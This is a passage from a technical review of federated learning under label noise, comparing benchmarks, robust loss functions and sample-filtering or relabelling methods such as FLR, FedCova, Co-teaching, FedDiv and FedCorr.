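On CIFAR-10, localised noise lowered accuracy more than globalised noise in every uneven split, and Liang and colleagues conclude that uneven data makes differences in noise between clients more harmful. With three classes per client, accuracy fell from 33.0% under globalised noise to 17.3% under localised noise when the noise was symmetric, and from 44.1% to 26.5% when it was pair flip. Under the Dirichlet split, the difference was only 3 to 4 points, less than the variation between repetitions.

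On even data every client holds every class, so localised noise differs from globalised noise only in its varying rates, and the two gave almost the same accuracy. Varying the noise rate between 30 and 50% therefore seems to do little harm in itself. Restricting wrong labels to the client's own classes probably causes most of the damage, because all of the wrong labels then compete directly with the client's other two classes, whereas most wrong labels under globalised symmetric noise name classes that the client doesn't otherwise have.

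Localised (client-specific) noise also isn't harder on every dataset. On MNIST with three classes per client, accuracy was higher under localised noise, at 59.8% against 53.0% for pair flip and 42.0% against 39.2% for symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, where each client held 50 classes, localised pair flip was milder too (47.0% against 40.5%). Dilution may explain the pair-flip results. The effect of localised noise therefore depends on which wrong labels each client can assign.

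### FNBench

Jiang and colleagues designed their benchmark to resemble a federation of many small devices. It splits the CIFAR-10 training images among 100 clients and trains a ResNet-18 for 120 rounds. Ten clients take part in each round, and each makes five passes over its own data. An average client thus takes part in 12 rounds and makes 60 passes over its data, compared with up to 2,500 in FedNoisy.

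They split the data first and then add the noise. The noise rate rises linearly from 0 at the first client to 40% at the last, so about 20% of all labels are wrong. In some runs it rises to 80% instead. In a "mixed" condition, half the clients have symmetric noise and the other half have pair-flip noise. The sharding split is the "pathological" split of McMahan and colleagues with five blocks per client instead of two, so a client has at most about five classes. The other two splits are Dirichlet with parameters 1.0 and 0.5, which are much milder than FedNoisy's 0.1.

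The results are F1 scores, in percent. F1 combines precision (the share of images the model assigns to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's images that the model finds).

| Labels | Sharding | Dirichlet 1.0 | Dirichlet 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 0–40% | 60.1 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| Pair flip, 0–40% | 54.3 | 76.8 | 63.8 |
| Mixed, 0–40% | 59.7 | 75.5 | 66.9 |
| Symmetric, 0–80% | 38.7 | 54.2 | 44.5 |

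These tables include no runs with correct labels, so we can use them to rank the conditions but not to measure how much of the shortfall is due to noise. Part of it is due to short training. With symmetric noise and the Dirichlet 1.0 split, reducing the batch size (the number of images per training step) from 128 to 32 raised FedAvg's score from 64.3 to 79.5. Smaller batches mean more steps in the same number of rounds. The 15.2-point gain is larger than any difference between symmetric noise and pair flip in the table.

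Pair flip lowers accuracy slightly less than symmetric noise under both Dirichlet splits, as in FedNoisy. With sharding, accuracy is 6 points lower under pair flip than under symmetric noise, whereas in FedNoisy's three-class split it was 11 points higher. The lower noise rate doesn't explain the disagreement, because FedNoisy's accuracy was still 6 points higher under pair flip at a rate of 20%. The number of classes per client, the number of clients, the length of training and the spread of noise rates also differ, and no experiment separates their effects. Chance may also contribute, since Jiang and colleagues averaged three runs but don't report the spread. Under Dirichlet 0.5, their accuracy was higher with mixed noise than with either of the two types it combines, which suggests that differences of 3 or 4 points are not reliable.

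On CIFAR-100, pair flip reduced accuracy less than symmetric noise in all three of FNBench's splits, by 2 to 6 points. On AGNews, a set of news texts in four categories, pair flip did more harm, with accuracy of 59.6% against 63.1% under symmetric noise. With four categories, symmetric noise is spread over only three wrong labels, which makes it more like pair flip, but AGNews also differs from CIFAR-100 in the type of data and the model used.

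In the benchmarks, symmetric noise harms plain FedAvg at least as much as pair flip at the same rate when a Dirichlet split divides images unevenly among clients. When each client holds a small, fixed number of classes, which type of noise does more harm depends on the set-up.

The results agree more clearly that accuracy falls when classes are spread unevenly across clients. In FNBench, moving from the Dirichlet 1.0 split to sharding lowered accuracy by 13 points under symmetric noise and 23 under pair flip. The pattern also holds for human labeling errors. With the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, 40% of which are wrong, FedAvg reached 88.4% accuracy on even data, 83.4% and 73.0% under the two Dirichlet splits, and 64.1% with sharding. On CIFAR-100N, accuracy fell less, from 57.2% on even data to 44.2% with sharding.

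These human labels did surprisingly little damage. In the Dirichlet splits, FedAvg scored 6 to 10 points higher with them than with artificial noise, even though the artificial noise had half the average rate. On CIFAR-100 the advantage was 11 to 17 points. The overall noise rate is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy a federation will reach. Jiang and colleagues remark on how well plain federated methods perform despite human errors but do not explain it. One difference is that the artificial noise rates range from 0 to 40% across clients, whereas the same pool of workers labelled all the images in the human sets.

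The benchmarks also report similar accuracy on Clothing1M, the dataset of shop photographs. FedAvg reached 71.0% in FedNoisy's even split and 69.3% in FNBench, where each client received a random 10,000 of the million images. FNBench calls that division non-IID, but random portions that large have nearly the same class mix. In FedNoisy's uneven splits, accuracy fell to 53.7% with five classes per client and to 48.4% under the Dirichlet split. Neither benchmark has a clean version of the training set for comparison, so the accuracy lost to the wrong labels themselves remains unknown.

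### What happens during training

In centralised training, test accuracy often rises at first and then falls as the model memorises wrong labels. Many defences rely on the early "warm-up" phase, because the model's predictions are most reliable then.

Jiang and colleagues checked for this curve in federated training on CIFAR-10. The rise and fall appeared when all clients had the same class mix and the same noise rate. It did not appear when noise rates differed between clients, whether or not the clients had the same class mix. They conclude that memorisation alone can't explain the harm from wrong labels in federated learning. A defence that switches on after a fixed number of warm-up rounds may therefore have no good time to start.

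The clients may still have been memorising even though the accuracy curve has no peak. Test accuracy is an indirect sign of memorisation, and a client with 40% wrong labels may begin to fit them at a different time from one with 5%, in which case averaging their models would blur the peak. Peng and colleagues measured memorisation directly and found a great deal of it in FedAvg models. It is therefore safer to assume that the accuracy curve won't reliably show when memorisation begins in a federation.

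Jiang and colleagues then examined the trained model's representations. A representation is the list of a few hundred numbers that a network computes from an image before assigning it a class. If the representations of the test images vary in many independent directions, the final layer has many ways to tell classes apart. To measure this variation, they computed the covariance matrix of the representations, which records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Its singular values give the amount of variation along each independent direction. When most of them are close to zero, the representations occupy only a few dimensions, which researchers call dimensional collapse.

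The singular values fell as the noise rate rose, on both even and uneven data, and most visibly among the 20 largest. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in which the model oversimplifies the data and loses distinctions that it needs. Representations lose dimensions when the smaller singular values fall by a greater proportion than the largest ones. A fall in the largest values alone would only mean that the representations vary less overall.

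They also suggest that the representations deteriorate before the predictions do, but they measured only the final model, so they can't tell which came first. A penalty that discourages collapse raised FedAvg's F1 score by only 2.3 points under symmetric noise and 1.2 under pair flip, so collapse probably causes only a small part of the damage, unless the penalty reverses little of the collapse. The penalty comes from earlier work on uneven data with correct labels. Representations collapse there too, so a server could not tell from a collapse alone whether the labels were wrong.

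Wrong labels also affect how far the shared model moves from one round to the next. Liang and colleagues measured this as the distance between successive sets of weights, ‖θ_t − θ_(t−1)‖. The steps shrank during training, but at a 40% noise rate they were larger than with correct labels, on both even and uneven data. A server can compute this distance from the models it already receives, without seeing any images or labels. Like the singular values, though, the distance depends on the data split as well as the noise, and it fluctuated much more from round to round on even data.

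## Loss functions and pretraining that resist wrong labels

The simplest defence changes only the loss that each client minimises. The server still averages the models as in FedAvg, and nobody needs clean data. Several such losses work well against symmetric noise but less well against asymmetric noise between similar classes.

### Why cross-entropy chases wrong labels

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Cross-entropy is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that its gradient weights each sample by 1/p, so training concentrates on samples with low p. This is useful when the labels are correct, because those are the samples the model still gets wrong, but when labels are noisy, many of those samples are mislabelled.

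Mean absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, which comes to 2 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability of that label. Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, approaches cross-entropy as q goes to zero and equals half the mean absolute error at q = 1. They mostly used q = 0.7.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) introduced symmetric cross-entropy in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*. It adds a reverse term to cross-entropy, in which the prediction and the label swap places. This puts the label's zeros inside a logarithm, so the paper replaces log 0 with a negative constant A. The reverse term then equals −A·(1 − p), a multiple of the mean absolute error, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. *NLKI* (2025) uses A = −4, with a weight of 0.1 on cross-entropy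 and 1 on the reverse term, which gives a full loss of −0.1·log p + 4(1 − p).

Suppose the model gives the assigned label a probability of 0.05 for a cat picture mislabelled "dog" and 0.90 for a correctly labelled picture. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up that label's raw score, the number the network computes before converting scores into probabilities.

| Loss | Value on the mislabelled cat | Push on the mislabelled cat | Push on the correct picture |
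|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.00 | 0.950 | 0.100 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.90 | 0.095 | 0.180 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 1.25 | 0.117 | 0.093 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 4.10 | 0.285 | 0.370 |

The wrong label produces a gradient almost ten times as large as the correct label's under cross-entropy, but only about half as large under mean absolute error.

These losses also slow learning. They depend only on p, so a correct label with a low p gets the same weak push as a wrong label with the same p. An untrained network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.01, where the push from mean absolute error is 50 times weaker than the push from cross-entropy. On correctly labelled CIFAR-100, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes with mean absolute error, but reached 39.9% in seven passes with cross-entropy. In a federation,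 this could reduce accuracy on classes that few clients hold, since the shared model gives their labels low probabilities for longest.

### When a loss tolerates noise

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry proved in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that a loss tolerates symmetric noise if its sum over all possible labels is constant, whatever the model predicts. For mean absolute error with C classes, this constant is 2C − 2. Cross-entropy fails the condition because its sum has no upper limit.

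The proof is short. With noise rate ε, a sample keeps its true label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise gets one of the C − 1 wrong labels at random. The losses on the wrong labels add up to B minus the loss on the true label, so the expected loss is

noisy loss = (1 − εC/(C − 1))·(clean loss) + εB/(C − 1).

For mean absolute error with ten classes and 40% noise, the expected loss on noisy labels is 0.56 times the loss on clean labels, plus 0.8. The same model therefore minimises both, as long as the noise rate ε is below (C − 1)/C, where C is the number of classes.

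This argument fails under asymmetric noise, because the wrong labels no longer carry equal weight and their losses don't combine into B. Ghosh and colleagues still proved tolerance, but only under three further conditions.

Mean absolute error resists asymmetric label noise only if, within each true class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong label. If 60% of cats are labeled "dog", a model that classifies cats as dogs has the lowest mean absolute error.

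The loss on any one label must also lie between 0 and B/(C − 1). Without this cap, the loss for a cat image could be B on a label that annotators never give to cats, such as "truck", and zero on both "cat" and "dog", so training would not favor either. Mean absolute error meets this condition.

Finally, some model must achieve zero loss on the correct labels, so the classes must be perfectly separable. Ghosh and colleagues call this condition restrictive, and ambiguous images violate it. Suppose annotators label 40% of cats as dogs but no dogs as cats, and a blurry image has a 0.7 probability of showing a cat. Its label is "cat" with probability 0.42. Mean absolute error is lowest when the model puts all its confidence on the most probable label, so the model predicts "dog", as it would with cross-entropy, and a robust loss therefore does not correct the shifted threshold that asymmetric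 noise causes.

These results concern expected loss, which a client with a few hundred images can't measure. A network that memorises every recorded label has a mean absolute error of zero on its training data, so the theorem does not rule out memorisation. In practice, much of the protection comes from the loss's small gradients on labels to which the network assigns low probability.

Wang and colleagues proved the same kind of tolerance for their reverse term, but the cross-entropy term beside it lacks that tolerance. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for converting other losses to have a constant sum. It also reports promising results on asymmetric and natural noise, although the constant sum alone guarantees tolerance only to symmetric noise.

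### Similar classes defeat the weak push

Ghosh and colleagues tested mean absolute error with randomly generated asymmetric matrices that kept the correct label most common. It raised accuracy from 58% to 97% on MNIST and from 49% to 61% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sabuncu used deeper networks and got very different results (accuracy in percent, centralised training):

| Data and noise | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Mean absolute error |
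|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 40% | 81.9 | 87.1 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes, 20% | 88.6 | 89.3 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes, 40% | 80.1 | 76.7 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 40% | 48.2 | 61.8 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, next class on the list, 40% | 42.7 | 47.2 | 8.2 |

In the "similar classes" rows, only five of the ten classes have errors, such as trucks labelled as automobiles and cats swapped with dogs, so a 40% rate there means that 20% of all labels are wrong. Generalised cross-entropy gains 5 points under symmetric noise but loses 3 under similar-class noise. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network may assign high confidence to wrong labels when the confused classes look alike.

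If the model gives the mislabelled cat a dog probability of 0.4 instead of 0.05, the push from mean absolute error rises from 0.095 to 0.48, close to its maximum, and the push from generalised cross-entropy rises to 0.32. Each is then about three times as strong as the same loss's push on the correctly labelled picture. These losses reduce the effect of wrong labels that the model rates as very unlikely, so they protect less against the plausible mistakes that human annotators mostly make.

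In federated learning, symmetric cross-entropy can also help under symmetric noise but hurt under other kinds of label noise. In FNBench's Dirichlet 1.0 split of CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found that it raised FedAvg's F1 score from 54.2 to 67.7 under symmetric noise of up to 80%. It lowered the score from 76.8 to 70.4 under pair flip of up to 40%, and from 83.4 to 75.0 on the human labels of CIFAR-10N.

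### FLR: holding on to early predictions

Networks often predict the true class of a mislabelled sample before they memorise its wrong label. Early-learning regularisation, a method from centralised training, keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each sample and penalises new predictions that depart from it. *Revisiting Early-Learning Regularization* (Kim, Kim and Yun, 2024) adapted this method to federated training as federated label-mixture regularisation (FLR).

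After a warm-up with plain FedAvg, each client keeps two running averages for every image: s, from the predictions of the shared model it receives, and m, from those of its own model during local training. It mixes them into a target t = α·s + (1 − α)·m and minimises

cross-entropy + λ·log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩).

Here p is the model's full list of class probabilities, and ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum of the class-by-class products of p and t. The second term falls as the prediction and the target agree more closely.

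Suppose a cat is mislabelled "dog", the model predicts 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and the target is 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Cross-entropy pushes the dog score up by 0.60, and the penalty pushes it down by 0.46·λ. With λ = 2 the downward push is 0.92, which is larger, so the model moves back towards "cat".

Kim and colleagues counted how often models reproduced the wrong labels in their training data. The table gives results in percent for CIFAR-10 with uneven classes and symmetric noise at every client.

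| Source of the target | Wrong labels memorised by the shared model | Wrong labels memorised by client models | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 32.4 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
| Client's predictions | 11.0 | 49.8 | 81.1 |
| Shared model's predictions | 14.1 | 20.7 | 82.1 |
| Mixture (FLR) | 8.1 | 15.4 | 83.0 |

The shared model's predictions help most at the clients, because a client's own model quickly memorises the wrong labels in a small dataset and its average soon contains the same errors. Clients compute and store both averages themselves, so they send nothing extra.

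There is less evidence on asymmetric noise. With evenly divided CIFAR-100 and asymmetric noise at 60% of clients, FedAvg reached 51.8% accuracy. Adding FLR to FedCorr, a method that relabels suspect samples, raised accuracy from 59.6% to 69.5%. FLR's target is only as good as the early predictions. If most clients confuse the same two classes, the shared model may learn that confusion early, and the penalty would then preserve it. FLR also needs a warm-up that ends before memorisation begins, which is hard to time when noise rates differ between clients. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that FLR may not suit every type of noise.

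### FedLSR and its failure with many classes

*Towards Federated Learning against Noisy Labels via Local Self-Regularization* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents FedLSR, which takes extra guidance from altered copies of the images. Each client runs both the original image and a rotated, flipped or recoloured copy through the network. It mixes the two predictions in random proportions, then "sharpens" the mixture by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. It then computes the loss from the sharpened prediction and the recorded label. A second term, called self-distillation, penalises differences between the two predictions before mixing, and its weight grows during a warm-up period.

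Sharpening changes a prediction of 0.6 cat, 0.3 dog and 0.1 horse into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the example is wrongly labeled "dog", this raises the cross-entropy loss from 1.20 to 1.63. According to the FedLSR paper, the increase makes the wrong label harder to fit. That explanation is incomplete, because a higher loss normally leads to larger training updates to reduce it.

The paper also describes replacing the raw scores in the loss with the sharpened probabilities. If the code does this literally, it converts the scores to probabilities twice, and the loss becomes almost exactly a constant minus the label's sharpened probability. This loss is close to mean absolute error, which would explain both FedLSR's resistance to noise and its later failure.

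On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, FedLSR raised accuracy under 40% pair flip from 63.1% to 88.3% when data was spread evenly across clients. When each client had five classes, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 76.3%. With evenly spread data, removing the sharpened mixture lowered accuracy to 64.9%, while removing self-distillation lowered it only to 83.1%.

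FedLSR did far worse than plain FedAvg on FNBench's uneven splits of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It scored between 3.4 and 5.4, while FedAvg scored between 20.5 and 45.6. Jiang and colleagues cite later work that identifies sharpening as the problem when there are many classes. FedLSR also did worse with a larger model. On CIFAR-10, its score fell from 70.7 with ResNet-18 to 31.9 with ResNet-50.

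### A penalty that ignores the labels

FNBench's decorrelation penalty is meant to counter dimensional collapse. Across each batch of images, the client scales each of the d numbers in the images' representations to mean 0 and variance 1, then computes their correlation matrix K. The penalty is the sum of K's squared entries, divided by d². It is smallest when the d numbers are uncorrelated, so that the variation spreads over all d directions.

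Jiang and colleagues added the penalty to 18 methods on CIFAR-10. Scores rose for 17 of them under both symmetric noise and pair flip, but the median gain was only about 1 point. Co-teaching, which filters samples with two networks, gained 4.9 points under symmetric noise and 2.1 under pair flip. Of the two strongest methods under pair flip, one gained 1.0 point and the other lost 0.1. The penalty takes little compute and seems safe to add, but it cannot replace a defence that deals with the labels.

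### FedCova: classes as directions

FedCova drops cross-entropy altogether. Zhong, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *FedCova*, train the network to turn each image into a list of 128 features and describe each class by the directions in which its features spread. A covariance matrix S_j records this spread for the images with label j, and S records it for all images together. In a batch of b images, of which b_j have label j, the client minimises

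½·Σ_j (b_j/b)·log det(S_j + δI) − ½·log det(S + δI).

Here log det measures the volume of a cloud of points, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small constant. The loss makes each class's cloud small and the overall cloud large, which pushes the classes into separate, nearly perpendicular directions. Recorded labels still determine each image's cloud, but the loss doesn't require any image to match its label exactly.

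The constant δ controls the penalty for a stray image. If mislabelled images add a variance of 0.01 in a direction that a class did not use before, log det rises by 2.4 when δ is 0.001 but by only 0.18 when δ is 0.05, roughly the best value in the experiments. At the larger δ, forcing those images into the wrong cloud therefore reduces the loss only slightly.

A round of FedCova works as follows:

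1. The server sends out the shared model and the shared covariance matrix of each class.
2. In some rounds, starting at round 200, noisy clients check their labels. A client can first subtract its own contribution from the shared matrices, so that its own errors don't confirm themselves. It then assigns each image to the class whose spread fits the features best and changes the label if the match is confident enough.
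3. Each client trains with the covariance loss.
4. Each client computes a covariance matrix per class and uploads the matrices with its model.
5. The server averages the models by dataset size and each class's matrices by the number of samples with that label.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, each of which held about half the classes. When 40% of clients had asymmetric noise, affecting an average of 30% of their labels, FedCova reached 88.0% accuracy and FedAvg reached 72.1%. When 60% of clients had noise, affecting an average of 70% of their labels, FedCova reached 87.3% and FedAvg 43.4%. The next best method in that setting, which uses a clean public dataset, reached 74.7%.

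FedCova did worse under symmetric noise of the same severity, at 80.7%. Zhong and colleagues explain that asymmetric errors entangle fewer classes, which is consistent with the loss formula. If each class occupies one direction with variance 1 and δ is 0.05, 30% wrong labels from a single class raise log det by 1.6, while the same number spread over nine classes raises it by 4.3, so there is more pressure to fit the spread-out errors.

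In the harshest asymmetric setting, about 42% of the pooled labels would be wrong if every client held the same amount of data, so the correct label probably remained the most common. These tests therefore don't show what happens past the reversal point. Some rival methods scored far below plain FedAvg, which suggests that the set-up did not suit them and that FedCova's lead over them may be inflated. The tests that removed individual components of FedCova used only symmetric noise. Shrinking δ to almost nothing lowered the score by 11 points, and removing the relabelling lowered it by 3.

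The extra upload is about 1.5% of the size of a ten-class ResNet-18, but it reveals something about each client's data, including the number of samples per label, which the server needs to average the matrices. Anybody could subtract δ, because it is a known constant, although Zhong and colleagues argue that it helps to hide the data. If only two clients hold a class, each can also recover the other's matrix exactly by subtracting its own. A client that holds a class alone has no outside evidence to check its labels against.

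### Pretraining without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, for example by making it give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture. Wrong labels cannot damage representations learned this way. The clients then need labels only to train the final layer, which turns representations into classes. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, this layer has about 5,000 of the network's 11.2 million parameters, so it has much less capacity than the full network to memorise individual errors.

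FedLTF, a federated example, starts from a self-supervised network and trains only the final layer on the noisy labels, a step called linear probing. The resulting model serves as a teacher when clients fine-tune all the layers of a second model. The second model learns from the teacher's predictions as well as the noisy labels, which limits how closely it fits the wrong labels.

Pretraining reduces memorisation but does not remove the bias from asymmetric noise. The final layer still learns how often annotators use each label, so its thresholds still shift. If most images in a class have the same wrong label, the model still learns to predict that label for the class.

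Robust losses can also be used to fine-tune pretrained models. *NLKI* uses symmetric and generalised cross-entropy to fine-tune small models that answer questions about pictures, on datasets where an estimated 10 to 30% of the labels are wrong, but its training is centralised. The largest model in the federated experiments described here is ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, so their results may not carry over to clients that fine-tune large language models.

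Experiments on Clothing1M show that the other defences can still help when training starts from a pretrained model. These experiments usually start with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, so its initial representations are also learned without the clients' labels. When Kim and colleagues divided the images among clients at random, FedAvg reached 67.7% accuracy, FLR 69.8% and generalised cross-entropy 63.6%. When Zhong and colleagues divided them unevenly, FedAvg reached 41.1% from a pretrained start and FedCova 61.4%.

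## Filtering and relabelling suspect samples on each client

With a robust loss, a client still trains on suspect labels, but they have less influence on the model. The client can instead drop those samples or replace their labels. To do either, it has to tell wrong labels from correct ones, and most methods use the training loss for this.

### The small-loss rule

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, so for part of training, samples with wrong labels tend to have higher losses. The small-loss rule treats low-loss samples as correct and the others as suspect. Some methods keep a fixed share of the samples. Others fit a two-component Gaussian mixture, which describes a client's losses as a blend of two bell curves, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. A standard algorithm, expectation-maximisation, estimates each curve's mean, spread and share of the samples. The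 client then calculates each sample's probability of belonging to the curve with the lower mean, and usually keeps the sample if that probability is above 0.5.

Suppose the lower curve covers 60% of the samples, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, and the upper curve covers the other 40%, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. A sample with a loss of 1.2 belongs to the lower curve with probability 0.62, so the client keeps it. At a loss of 1.5, the probability is 0.06.

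The fit always produces two groups, even when every label is correct. A client with clean data will therefore flag some correctly labelled samples if it builds a filter from its own losses alone (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, *FedDiv*).

### Why asymmetric noise weakens the rule

Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of each class, and a model has learned the resulting label probabilities exactly. For a clear picture of a cat, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, so a correct label has a loss of −log 0.6 = 0.51. Under pair flip, it gives "dog" the remaining 0.4, so that wrong label has a loss of 0.92. Under symmetric noise with ten classes, the 0.4 is split evenly among nine wrong labels, so each has a probability of only 0.044 and a loss of 3.11.

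Real losses scatter around these values. If the standard deviation is 0.4 in both groups, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies 31% of the samples under pair flip and fewer than 0.1% under symmetric noise. The mixture also becomes hard to fit, because two equally large bell curves merge into a single hump once their means are less than two standard deviations apart. Under pair flip, this happens when the standard deviation exceeds 0.2.

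Beyond the reversal point, the filter keeps the wrong labels because their loss is lower. With 60% pair flip, wrong labels have a loss of 0.51 and correct ones 0.92.

One-sided errors cause a different problem. Suppose a client has equally many cats and dogs, and its staff label 40% of the cats as dogs but label every dog correctly. The losses are then close to 0 for dogs, 0.51 for correctly labelled cats and 0.92 for mislabelled cats. A two-component mixture will probably put the dogs in one group and all the cats in the other, and the client would then discard its correctly labelled cats along with the mislabelled ones.

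These figures describe a model that has already learned the annotators' systematic errors. A model from earlier in training might separate correct labels from wrong ones better. But networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples early, and a systematic confusion between classes is such a pattern, so there may be little time to filter before the model learns it.

### Two networks that choose for each other

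If a network selects its own training samples, its mistakes come back to it. A wrong label that slips through makes similar labels look more plausible in the next round of selection. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, tried to break this loop with two networks that start from different random weights. For each batch of images:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every sample.
2. Each network picks the share R of samples with the lowest loss.
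3. Each network trains on the samples that the other one picked.

R starts at 100% and falls to 1 − ε over the first ten passes through the data. The table gives test accuracy in percent from their centralised experiments. The middle column is for a method in which a single network filters its own samples.

| Data and noise | No filter | One network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pair flip, 45% | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
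| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 50% | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100, pair flip, 45% | 32.0 | 31.6 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 50% | 25.2 | 39.0 | 41.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the second network adds 14 points under pair flip but only 3 under symmetric noise. A network that filters its own samples seems to do worst when mislabelled samples from a class share the same wrong label. On CIFAR-100, neither filter helps much against pair flip.

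Co-teaching needs the noise rate as an input, and its accuracy is sensitive to the value used. On MNIST with 45% pair flip, accuracy was 87.6% when the networks dropped as many samples as were mislabelled. It was 66.7% when they dropped half that number, 97.9% when they dropped 25% more, and 69.5% when they dropped 50% more. In a federation, the right share to drop differs from client to client. *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (Jiang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested Co-teaching on clients with noise rates from 0 to 40% and dropped 20% of the samples at every client. A client with perfect labels then loses a fifth of its correct samples, while at a client with 40% wrong labels, at least a quarter of the samples kept are mislabelled.

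### Help from other clients

Splitting CIFAR-10 across 100 clients gives each one 500 training images on average, which is little data for fitting a filter. Several methods therefore use what other clients have learned.

In FedDiv, clients build the filter together. Each client fits the two bell curves to its own losses and uploads the six numbers that describe them (two means, two variances and two shares). The server averages these over all clients, weighted by dataset size, and sends the resulting filter with the next model. Each client applies the filter to the shared model's losses. If the filter flags at least 10% of the samples, the client discards their labels and relabels the ones on which the shared model is at least 75% confident. The client then trains only on images for which the shared model and its own model predict the same class. Before comparing the predictions, it lowers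 its own model's scores for the classes that model predicts most often, because a model trained mainly on dogs tends to predict "dog".

Li and colleagues tested FedDiv on an uneven split of CIFAR-10 in which each class had a 30% chance of appearing at a given client. About 60% of clients were noisy, with random labels on at least half of their images. FedAvg reached 67.8% accuracy and FedDiv reached 85.3%. FedDiv's accuracy fell to 81.3% when each client used its own filter instead of the shared one. Li and colleagues did not test asymmetric noise. A shared filter also treats a given loss the same way at every client, so a client whose classes are hard to recognise will have more of its correct samples flagged.

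FedFixer, the method of Ji and colleagues, gives each client a second model that never leaves the device. This personalised model can learn the particular features of the client's data, while the shared model brings in knowledge from other clients. The two models select samples for each other, as in Co-teaching, but without fixing in advance what share to keep. A model keeps a sample if the loss on its recorded label is below the average loss over all possible labels.

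That condition is equivalent to the label's probability exceeding the geometric mean of all the class probabilities. With C classes the geometric mean is never above 1/C, so the rule keeps every correct label that the model rates better than chance, as Ji and colleagues prove. The rule is much less strict about plausible wrong labels. If the model in the pair-flip example gives 0.6 to cat, 0.392 to dog and 0.001 to each of the other eight classes, the average loss is 5.67, and the wrong label "dog" passes easily with a loss of 0.94. In the symmetric example the average is 2.85, so a wrong label with a loss of 3.11 fails. FedFixer also has a penalty that pushes the models towards confident predictions, which might lower the probability of "dog" enough to help. Ji and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it does, because the errors they added to MNIST and CIFAR-10 were random. On Clothing1M,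 whose real errors are asymmetric, FedFixer reached 70.5%, more than any other method they compared, but they did not test how much the penalty contributed.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *FedRN*, let clients borrow each other's models. One round works as follows:

1. The server holds a copy of each client's latest model and scores how useful it would be to the client that is about to train. Training accuracy makes up 60% of the score. The other 40% is the similarity between the two clients' predictions for the same image of random noise, which indicates whether they hold similar classes.
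2. The server sends the client the one or two highest-scoring models together with the shared model.
3. The client retrains the final layer of each borrowed model on the samples that its own model considers clean.
4. Every model, including the client's own, fits a mixture to the losses it gives. The client averages the resulting probabilities, weighted by score, and trains only on samples above 0.5.

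The retraining in step 3 is important because a borrowed model may have learned little about the borrower's classes. Without it, accuracy dropped from 67.6% to 58.7% under symmetric noise with about two classes per client. The use of training accuracy is more doubtful. In the experiments it followed the clients' noise rates closely, with a correlation above 0.93, but it measures how easy the labels are to learn, so a client that labelled every one of its cats "dog" would score well.

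*Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes an earlier method, usually called RFL, in which clients share class centroids. A centroid is the average of the feature vectors that the network computes for a client's images of one class. The server merges these into global centroids, which keep class boundaries consistent across clients. Each client trains on its low-loss samples and takes replacement labels from the shared model.

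### Replacing labels

A client that drops a sample loses the image as well as the label. Relabelling keeps the image and replaces its label with the class a model predicts. *FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) relabels samples in three stages.

The first stage identifies noisy clients. The server passes the model from one client to the next, without averaging, until all have trained it, and it makes five such tours on CIFAR-10. Each client also uploads its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a number that describes how many independent directions its predictions spread in. LID depends on how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line (dimension 1) and quadruples it if they spread over a plane (dimension 2). Wrong labels raise a client's LID because they pull predictions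 out of their clusters in many directions. The server adds up each client's LID scores over the tours and uses a two-component mixture model to split the clients into clean and noisy. Noisy clients then fit another mixture model to their sample losses and relabel the samples with the highest losses if the shared model is confident enough.

In the second stage, only clients with an estimated noise rate of at most 10% continue to train the model. The remaining clients then use the refined model to relabel every image on which it is confident. The third stage is ordinary FedAvg on all clients with the new labels.

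Pair flip should weaken the LID signal, because mislabelled cats are all labelled "dog" and their predictions spread along one line instead of in up to nine directions. FedCorr's experiments don't show how much this matters, since they replace labels at random.

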